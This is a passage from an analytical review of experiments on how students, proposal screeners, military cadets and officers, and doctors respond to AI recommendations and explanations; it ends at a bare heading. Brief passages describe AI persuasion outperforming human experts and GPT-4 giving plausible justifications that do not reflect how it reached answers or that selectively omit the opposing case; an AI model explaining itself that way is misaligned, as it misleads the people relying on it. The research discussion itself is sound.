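As in the Diner's Dilemma, participants gave no initial answer, so we cannot tell how many changed their minds. They rated their confidence only after deciding, and nobody had tested their skill at predicting exam results. We can therefore learn about ordinary readers of AI explanations from this experiment, but very little about confident ones.

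In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues got a much better result from written reasoning. Eighty students answered ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which asks readers to find the flaw or hidden assumption in a short argument. All of them saw answers from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers had arranged for six to be right and four wrong. Students who also saw the AI's written reasoning got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The AI's answers alone would have scored 60%.

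This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments. Part of the reason may be that the questions are about arguments, so the question, the answer and the reasoning are all in words, and a student can find a bad step by reading. To check a written explanation of a shape puzzle, the student has to turn sentences back into pictures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an account of similar research from Stanford University, makes the related point that people engage with an explanation if reading it is easier than doing the task, and otherwise accept the AI's answer.

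The logic experiment also has weaknesses. Each group had only 20 students, and all its evidence about spotting errors comes from four wrong answers. Explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, which is odd if explanations help by giving people reasoning to check. The model's explanations may have been clearer. The logic experiment also used a newer model than the experiments with puzzles and exam predictions, and nobody has separated the effect of the task from that of the model.

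### Judging proposals when nobody knows the answer

Many professional decisions have no known correct answer. The closest example in these experiments is the screening of proposals at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people decide which of 48 real submissions to a global health competition should go forward. Participants made some decisions unaided. For others, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the submission, and in one condition it also gave written reasons.

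Lane and colleagues classed 72 of the 228 participants as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve. The other 156 were community screeners. The experts had a form of professional standing, but a sponsor may never have screened a proposal, and the researchers did not test anyone's skill. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, which makes the findings sound more relevant to professionals than they are.

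With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. Written reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on matters of opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The effects were similar for the experts affiliated with the programme and the community screeners.

The explanation counted most when readers had few facts to compare it with, which is the opposite of what should happen. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's reasons were plausible stories that did not necessarily reflect how the model had reached its answer.

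The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a submission on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with reasons. They may have read more closely and noticed flaws in the reasons, or they may have already disagreed and clicked around looking for support. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

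Two versions of the study differ on whether the reasons made decisions worse. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that screeners did better with AI help of either kind than without it, and that reasons increased compliance without improving quality. In the 2026 version, which Wright quotes, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. In both versions, "better" means closer to an expert panel's verdict, and nobody yet knows which of the ventures will succeed.

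Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by a technology consultancy, reports that unaided screeners reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. Screeners who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. If people either follow the advice or decide as they would have without it, screeners followed the AI in roughly 46% of cases, and the reasons changed which recommendations they followed more than how many.

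### Right advice and wrong advice

The experiments disagree about whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

| Experiment | Effect of the explanation when the advice was right | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, shape puzzles (disagreements only) | Correct final answers went from 64.8% to 62.0% | Correct final answers stayed at 33.7% |
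| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Acceptance was 89.2%, against 62.5% without reasons | Students found the right answer 47.5% of the time, against 27.5% without reasons |
| Marusich and colleagues, exam results and incomes | People accepted the advice somewhat more often | Acceptance rose by at least as much |
| Lane and colleagues, proposals (later version) | People followed more of the sound recommendations to reject | People rejected more proposals that the panel would have kept |

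Both columns improved only for the logic questions. Even there, students who read the reasoning left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The paper also reports identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the improvement in error correction needs confirming.

The result from Marusich and colleagues comes from an exploratory analysis. When people saw only the predictions, they followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones, presumably because some wrong predictions looked odd beside the facts about the student. Adding reasons narrowed that gap. A paragraph that explains away a student's poor attendance, for example, makes a bad prediction easier to believe.

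Okoone reports that the written reasons led screeners to let through fewer weak proposals but also to reject more good ones. In a competition for new ideas, losing a good idea may do more harm than spending an extra hour on a bad one. A bank looking for fraud might prefer the opposite trade-off. For an army, which error is worse would depend on whether the recommendation was to fire or to hold fire.

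Explanations can also make people reject advice more often without making them better at judging when to reject it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which participants overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A person can know that a system used a doubtful factor without knowing whether its answer in a particular case is wrong.

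Alex Chan of Harvard Business School let participants choose whether to see the AI's explanation, whereas the earlier experiments made it hard to miss. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), his participants played loan officers reviewing real applications for $10,000 loans, with an AI that flagged the riskier applicants. They often declined to see why it had flagged someone, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They declined more often when their bonus depended on the loan's repayment. An overworked professional whose performance review depends on speed or results might skip explanations for the same reasons.

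### People and AI together

Explanations are supposed to help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on such pairs. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, the pairs did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to fall short on decisions and to do better on creative work.

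AI advice still improved people's answers in another puzzle experiment, by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 students and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students got 24.6% right without advice and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, depending on the display. Those with advice did no better than if they had copied every AI answer. Adding reasons, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Digital Health Insights reports that written explanations also didn't improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy.

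Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better where people alone outperformed the AI. This is encouraging for experts, and a reason not to apply results from struggling students directly to them. A person who is usually right has more to contribute than someone guessing at shapes, and may be better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

The studies in that analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly predate today's language models. A newer forecasting study had a similar result. According to Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026), researchers asked 346 experienced managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 new ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The best AI model ordered nearly four in five pairs correctly, and the best people about three in five. When the researchers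 combined human forecasts with the AI's, the results were less accurate than the AI's alone. But none of the managers saw the AI's forecast or its reasons, so the study shows that deferring to the AI would have made their forecasts more accurate, but not whether an explanation would have led them to defer.

### Persuasion by evidence

The people in these experiments mostly read one short explanation per case. A system that can argue back may be far more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

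AI developers have published rules about how their models may use this ability. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda by manipulating users psychologically, concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to change people's minds through evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

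Such rules would exclude the exaggerated style that Marusich and colleagues requested from GPT-4o, but they would do less about the neutral style, which increased reliance the most. A calm paragraph about why a proposal should fail can be accurate in every sentence and still lead a screener to reject a good idea. Deliberately leaving out the case for the proposal would break OpenAI's rule, and a system designed to justify its own recommendation does something close to that every time. Okoone reports that the researchers behind the proposal study want to test a display in which the AI gives reasons for both accepting and rejecting a submission.

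## Experiments with soldiers, officers and security professionals

Unlike the students in the puzzle experiments, soldiers and intelligence analysts are trained for the work, and their careers depend on doing it well. But researchers have run far fewer experiments with them, and have seldom asked them how sure they were of an answer before showing them advice. In some studies participants saw only an AI's answer, in others they saw labels on a video, and only two groups saw anything that counts as an explanation.

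### Forecasters and analysts

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that members of the public generally gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did, which made them less accurate. The researchers measured how far these experienced professionals changed their estimates, but the algorithm gave no reasons for its numbers. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see what supports it, reasons might have helped.

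Another early study, *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), did vary the explanation. It reports two sets of experiments from a fellowship at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The first set compared people who considered themselves experts on the subject with people who did not. The non-experts accepted significantly more recommendations when the AI presented them in a different format each time, and their answers to a later survey suggest that they knew they were doing so. A new format is no reason to believe an answer, so we can infer little from this result about how good their judgement was.

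In the second set, experienced professionals worked with AI agents that explained their recommendations in varying detail. The professionals were more accurate with the more explainable agents. They also said that they relied on those agents more, but their decisions showed that they did not. Those who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Hood points out that this conflicts with the usual expectation that easier-to-interpret recommendations will improve relations between people and AI.

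Accuracy may have risen while reliance stayed the same because the professionals became better at choosing which recommendations to accept. For example, an analyst might accept 12 of 20 recommendations with or without explanations, but 8 of the accepted recommendations might be right without explanations and 10 with them. That would be calibrated reliance, and counting acceptances would not detect it. The explanations may also have drawn the professionals' attention to useful details, helping them solve more cases by themselves. Either effect would be useful, even if the experts disliked the system.

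Hood then let professionals choose how much explanation to see. They were more accurate when they had a choice, whichever level they chose, and they disliked the AI less. He concludes that the choice may matter more than the extra detail. This complicates the case for explanations, and it fits with Sunstein and Gaffe's view that a desire for control is one cause of algorithm aversion.

However, I would be wary of a system that leaves everything up to the user, because Chan's loan officers often chose to avoid seeing why the AI had flagged an applicant.

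Both studies predate today's language models, and Hood did his research in 2020 and 2021. Current models can answer an analyst's follow-up questions, which gives her much more control than choosing a level of detail does.

### An adviser that had passed its tests

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's experiment at West Point varied what cadets learned about the adviser's testing, but offered no explanations. In May 2025, 236 cadets tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time pressure. In the ten test rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds.

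After each answer, a supposed teammate offered its own identification, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The teammate was an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others. The cadets read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that its testing and training were still under way. Kahn and colleagues randomised the source, the description and whether the identification was right. In about one round in nine, the cadets read that the team could not be reached and moved on without a chance to revise, so the experiment did not measure how often people change an answer just from looking again.

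The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger, like nearly all the cadets.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
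| With an AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| With a human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| With an "extensively tested" adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| With an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second and third rows should match, but the tables give about twice the rate in the text. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The text probably divides the switches made with one kind of adviser by the rounds with both kinds, which would roughly halve every rate. Every adviser was either an AI or a human, so the overall rate should fall between the rates for the two. For the public, though, the 23% in the tables is almost exactly their sum (12.1 + 11.1 = 23.2). For the cadets, the sum is 12.6, fairly close to 14. If this explanation is right, cadets changed their answer in about 17% of rounds with the "extensively tested" adviser and 9% with the other. The comparison between the two descriptions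 would still hold, since the mistake affects both equally.

These rates count all rounds with advice, including rounds where the adviser agreed with the cadet. The advice was right at random about half the time, so it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, however good the cadets were. A rate of 14% over all rounds therefore means cadets switched in at most about 28% of disagreements.

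The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, a statistically significant difference. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The matched members of the public responded to neither the description of the testing nor the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence that justifies confidence in a system.

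The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the description. A single sentence on a screen changed the cadets' decisions, but those who trusted this adviser more gained nothing by doing so. Their response was reasonable, since they had no way to know this and, in real work, a well-tested system probably is better than an untested one. But a system can be tested extensively and still perform badly.

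It is also unclear whether the response is specific to cadets. The 702 people came from a larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the full sample, people switched significantly more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested at length. The smaller group may have been too small or too young to show this effect.

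The 2024 study also tested whether knowledge of AI affects how people use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew least about AI to reject an algorithm's advice most, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and people who knew more to fall somewhere between. Automation bias roughly followed this pattern. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, and Kahn and colleagues argue that they had already passed the stage at which a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Knowledge of AI is separate from skill at the task, though, since an experienced pilot could identify every aircraft correctly without knowing anything about AI.

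### What the cadets did with right and wrong advice

To see whether switching helped, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which the cadets could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the paper's model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The difference is impressive because the cadets had probably started with the right answer more often, so more of them could have been talked out of it.

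The figures for right advice are much harder to interpret. The paper reports "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and concludes that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. But the cadets' percentage is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. Only about 258 of those would have had right advice, so if all 229 were rejections of right advice, the cadets rejected it almost nine times out of ten.

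The likely explanation is that the count of rejections includes everyone who didn't switch, even cadets whose first answer was already right. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 200 of the 229 cases were agreement, and the cadets rejected right advice in about 30 of 60 disagreements. The same calculation for the public gives about 300 rejections in 380 disagreements. These estimates are crude, since the aircraft were harder to see in the test than during practice, but they suggest that the cadets may have been much better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

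For the same reason, someone needs to recount the rounds before readers can rely on the paper's finding that people in both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI explain the cadets' better results, but accept that their experiment can't prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. The groups also differed in that 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. Practice scores may matter too. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had little reason to stick to their first answer. However, practice scores showed no effect on following wrong advice in the statistical model.

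The cadets were beginning to gain professional standing, and the researchers measured their skill at the task but didn't ask how sure they were of each answer. The researchers acknowledge that a cadet who kept his answer may have distrusted the AI or may just have felt confident. The attitude questions don't settle which. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the public changed their answers far more often. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people, so they might welcome a system and still overrule it.

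### Labels on a video

In the West Point experiment, the advice arrived after the cadet had answered, whereas software that analyses a camera feed marks objects while the soldier watches. Ethicists disagree about whether this will improve soldiers' decisions. Some hope that it will prevent mistakes and save civilians, while others fear that soldiers will hand over their judgement, partly because sharing the blame with a machine makes a terrible decision easier to bear, an effect known as moral buffering. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, point out that both sides assume soldiers will pay attention to the system.

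They tested this in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting a patrol 500 metres away in an area where civilians also carried weapons. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared near the patrol, and the trainee had to decide whether to click the mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

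In one set of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. In the first set, the object the stranger was holding made a very large difference. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as is standard for this kind of model, trainees watching the sharper clips were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people carrying cameras, so they had room to improve with help.

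For the sharper clips of the second set, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 95%, so the labels could hardly have improved it.

With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. In the sharper clips of the first set, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but given the margin of error, the odds of a right decision with a correct label could have been anywhere from a third lower than average to 50% higher. The published analysis also averages the effect of labels over rifle and camera clips. A correct "camera" label might have stopped some trainees from shooting, while a correct "rifle" label could have done little for people who were already right 93% of the time. Averaging the two would make the effect of the "camera" label look smaller.

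Before they began, the trainees learned that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading. Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The warning gave no error rate, so trainees could not tell from it whether the software failed rarely or half the time. If each trainee saw a balanced set of clips, the labels were wrong half the time. In that case the labels could not help them tell a camera from a rifle, and trainees who ignored them were no worse off.

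This is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, which seems plausible, but the researchers inferred that confidence from the result. The trainees also didn't give a first answer without labels, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The labels also gave no reasons. A box marked "rifle" is the software's classification of one object, not a recommendation to shoot. An explanation might have pointed out the barrel, or shown an earlier frame in which the stranger's hands were clearer. The experiment shows that trainee officers can disregard an unexplained answer when they can see the same picture, but not how they would respond to an explained one.

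### Source data and the decision to strike

The most relevant military study of explanations is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a close copy of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the plan for the project, in which participants would assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts in simulated decisions.

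Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage (civilian deaths and destruction). Moral buffering would suggest the opposite, since people who wanted a machine to share the blame should have welcomed it most in the strikes that were hardest to justify.

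The participants may have been right to be more careful with the AI. A commander can call an intelligence officer to ask where a report came from, and that officer is also accountable if it is false. In their plan, the University of Haifa researchers named gaps in accountability as one reason people might rely more on human analysts, but left open whether people would defer to the AI instead. The experiment had no set of correct answers about which strikes should have gone ahead, so it shows algorithm aversion only in the sense of a preference for human information.

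The most important result here is the effect of more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap, while the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) claims only that explainable features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Neither account gives the size of the gap before or after, which matters because a gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing.

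The researchers may have randomised the source of the intelligence but not the explanation. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's post. The comment, which gives page numbers from the paper, says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second added three points of source data to each strike scenario. If it is accurate, the effect of the explanation comes from comparing two separate experiments. Other differences between them, such as who took part, how the scenarios read or what had been in the news that week, could also have changed the gap.

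Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of participants approved a strike on a human officer's word and 50% on the AI system's. If both groups then saw the source data, the gap could close because approvals with the system rose to 60%, which would mean that explanations made people more willing to act on the AI. It could also close because approvals with the human officer fell to 50%, which would mean that explanations made people more careful about human intelligence. That would be a good result for civilians, but it wouldn't be evidence that explanations persuade sceptics. The claim about more thoughtful evaluation would fit either outcome.

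Participants also had no earlier judgement of their own to give up. They read about a target they had never seen and decided whether to approve an attack on it. None had first concluded that the building was a school and then been told by a system that it was a weapons store. The study therefore can't show how often people switch to a system's answer, or whether source data would change the mind of an officer who had already decided. It shows what makes people willing to accept a machine's information when they start without a view, which is common in targeting work.

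The finding of no automation bias shouldn't be too reassuring either. With the invented numbers above, half of the participants would still approve strikes on the system's recommendation, which would be a serious problem if most of those strikes were mistakes, even though the participants trusted human officers more. To detect automation bias, the researchers would have had to give participants evidence that a recommendation was wrong and see whether they followed it anyway. Another commenter on Schneier on Security's post wondered whether participants were more careful because researchers were watching, which is a fair question about any experiment with imaginary strikes.

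Personal characteristics affected the decisions too. According to the first commenter, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, and people with more technological knowledge were more certain of their decisions. If that summary is right, two officers could read the same source data and decide differently for reasons that no display addresses. All the participants had some professional standing, but "military personnel" is a broad category in a country with conscription. Certainty about a decision is also different from certainty before seeing advice. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

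### Why the Israeli and Australian results differ

The Israeli personnel, who seemed to respond to explanations, had very different evidence from the Australian trainees, who seemed to ignore the AI. The Australians could see the stranger, so a label added little to what they saw. The Israelis had only the information in the scenario, and the source data was the closest they could get to seeing the target. An officer at a desk deciding about a building 40 kilometres away is in much the same position as the Israelis.

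The displays differed just as much in content. Unlike a word beside a box, three pieces of source data give a reader something to check. The warning about errors may have made the Australian trainees even more sceptical.

The researchers also measured different outcomes, so both results could be true of the same army. In the Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues counted right decisions. A label could influence people without changing that count if its helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. The Israeli study compared approval of strikes based on AI intelligence with approval of strikes based on human intelligence, and there was no right answer. The Australian experiment had no human adviser, so it could not have found the preference that the Israeli one did. It was also about 25 times smaller.

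The West Point results fit this account fairly well. Cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, and it made little difference whether their adviser was a human or an AI. But they were doing a pattern-recognition exercise, whereas the Israelis preferred human intelligence most when many civilians might die. Officers who treat human and AI advice alike in training might not do so when lives depend on the answer.

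An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by having officers decide about a target and rate their confidence, then decide again after seeing a recommendation. Half the officers, chosen at random, would also see the source data. Some recommendations would be wrong, and officers who looked closely at the data could tell. Researchers could then count how many of the most confident officers who had disagreed with a recommendation switched to it, separately for right and wrong recommendations. None of the military experiments above has done all of this.

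### Senior commanders

None of these experiments was designed to test the people who approve the most serious strikes. The West Point cadets were about 22 years old, and the Australians were still students. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to these errors.

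It is hard to guess how a general would differ from a cadet. The experiments by See and colleagues suggest that feeling powerful makes people discount advice, and a general has more power than a cadet. Yaniv's better-informed students moved least towards advice that was far from their own view. But a general spends much of her career acting on reports from people she can't check up on, and has probably seen confident staff officers proved wrong. Long experience could make her quicker than a trainee to ask for the source data and better at reading it.

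She also rarely decides alone. Lawyers, intelligence staff and subordinate commanders may all see the recommendation before she does, and one of them may present it to her as their own. An explanation might then mainly influence a major who reads it closely, while the general sees a single slide. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams to study a related problem, in which standing orders require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

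Surveys have asked senior US officers what kinds of AI they would trust, but their answers don't show what they would do when a system contradicts them. Senior officers are hard to recruit for experiments because there are few of them, they have little time, and they may not want a record of how often they were wrong. West Point offered cadets bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing a survey, and more than half still didn't complete it.

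## Experiments with doctors and other health professionals

Researchers have tested AI explanations on practising experts far more often in medicine than in the military. Several teams recorded doctors' decisions before showing them any advice. But most teams grouped doctors by professional standing, such as specialty or years of practice, and few reported whether the doctors who were most confident about a case responded differently than others.

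### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), a study by a group at Imperial College London, isolated the effect of adding an explanation to an AI recommendation. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors, with a median of 11 years' clinical experience, each reviewed 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, they saw either the medical details alone or those details with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses and the factors that had counted most towards them.

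The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with or without an explanation. Doctors' years of experience and attitudes to AI made little or no difference to how close their doses were to the AI's.

These figures compare different doctors on the same patient, so they don't show how much any one doctor's decision changed. There is also no agreed best dose for sepsis to judge the changes against. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. Some doctors said the factors on the screen made no physiological sense. A system meant to outdo experts is most useful when it finds a pattern they miss, but doctors are least likely to believe an explanation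 based on an unfamiliar pattern.

The same group then ran an experiment in a mock ward instead of on a screen. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, prescribed both drugs and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six that each physician saw were unsafe because a dose was extremely high or low.

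Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice about equally often, though juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. A researcher playing the bedside nurse used scripted comments to try to talk physicians out of their decisions, and succeeded 5% of the time.

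These physicians could clearly recognise dangerous advice. It is unclear whether the explanations helped, because every physician saw them and an extreme dose is easy to spot without one. However, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician may therefore reject an extreme dose and still move her own prescription towards it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people turn to an explanation when a recommendation seems wrong. It used data from 19 physicians, half of the group, whose eye-tracking glasses worked well enough to show where they looked. They looked at the AI's screen as a whole 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They also looked at each explanation about a quarter more often (94 looks against 75), but with so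 few physicians that difference could be chance. The paper concludes that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice, which is fair, but it had too few participants to rule out a small benefit.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

The intensive-care doctors in the 2023 experiment rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses any closer to the AI's. In the mock ward, the physicians' ratings of each explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital choosing software would learn little about which explanations its doctors would use by asking them which ones they found helpful.

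A study of staff who plan nurses' shifts had a similar result. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested prototype scheduling software on 16 people at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies and four registered nurses. The managers rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5. The software proposed six changes to a monthly rota, such as giving a nurse the day off when too many people were on a shift. Each participant accepted or declined six proposals without explanations and six with them.

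Participants accepted an average of 4.44 proposals without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.69 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 5.75 with them. Yet in interviews, 11 of them called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

When the advice panel contained explanations, the typical share of viewing time that participants gave it rose from 19% to 24%, while the share they gave the rota fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that people took the explanation as reassurance and did less checking of their own. That may be right, but a panel with more text would draw more looks anyway.

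Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect on acceptance. The explanations also gave very little information. One read only "reduction of overstaffing, reduction of understaffing", which an experienced planner could have worked out from the staff numbers on the screen. Nobody had established which proposals were good, so the study can't show whether anyone should have accepted more of them.

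Participants who felt surer of their decisions accepted fewer of the software's proposals, and explanations did not reliably change this. But they rated their confidence only after deciding, so their confidence may have been a result of rejecting proposals rather than the cause.

Explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses but no more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023; final version 2024), by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, tested an AI that pointed to the features a dermatologist would look for. More than 100 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, reports that in such a comparison, explained advice raised clinicians' confidence by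 about 12% but did not improve their accuracy over advice without explanations.

Doctors can also say that they distrust a source and follow it anyway. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

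### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for explanations in medicine comes from a trial of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave each radiologist 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three forms of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

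Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with less.

Part of this gain came from more accurate AI output rather than from how the radiologists used the explanations. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step and 15 when giving only a brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage for the reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which every form of the output was right or every form was wrong. In those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning and 89.6% with the brief diagnosis. They point out that this check discards the cases where AI help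 made the most difference.

They attribute the gain to radiologists spotting flaws in the AI's reasoning. Their figures on wrong advice don't support that very well.

| What the radiologist saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |

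(Each range covers cases in which the AI's explanation was sound and cases in which it was flawed.)

Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning gave the same wrong answer as the AI about as often as those who saw only the brief diagnosis, but they agreed with its right answers more often. Whether the explanation contained errors made little difference. The ranked list did the most harm, perhaps because a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

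None of these radiologists diagnosed the case before seeing the AI's output. The trial therefore shows that long reasoning can be associated with better decisions by experienced specialists, but it doesn't show that such reasoning changes the mind of a specialist who already disagrees with the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

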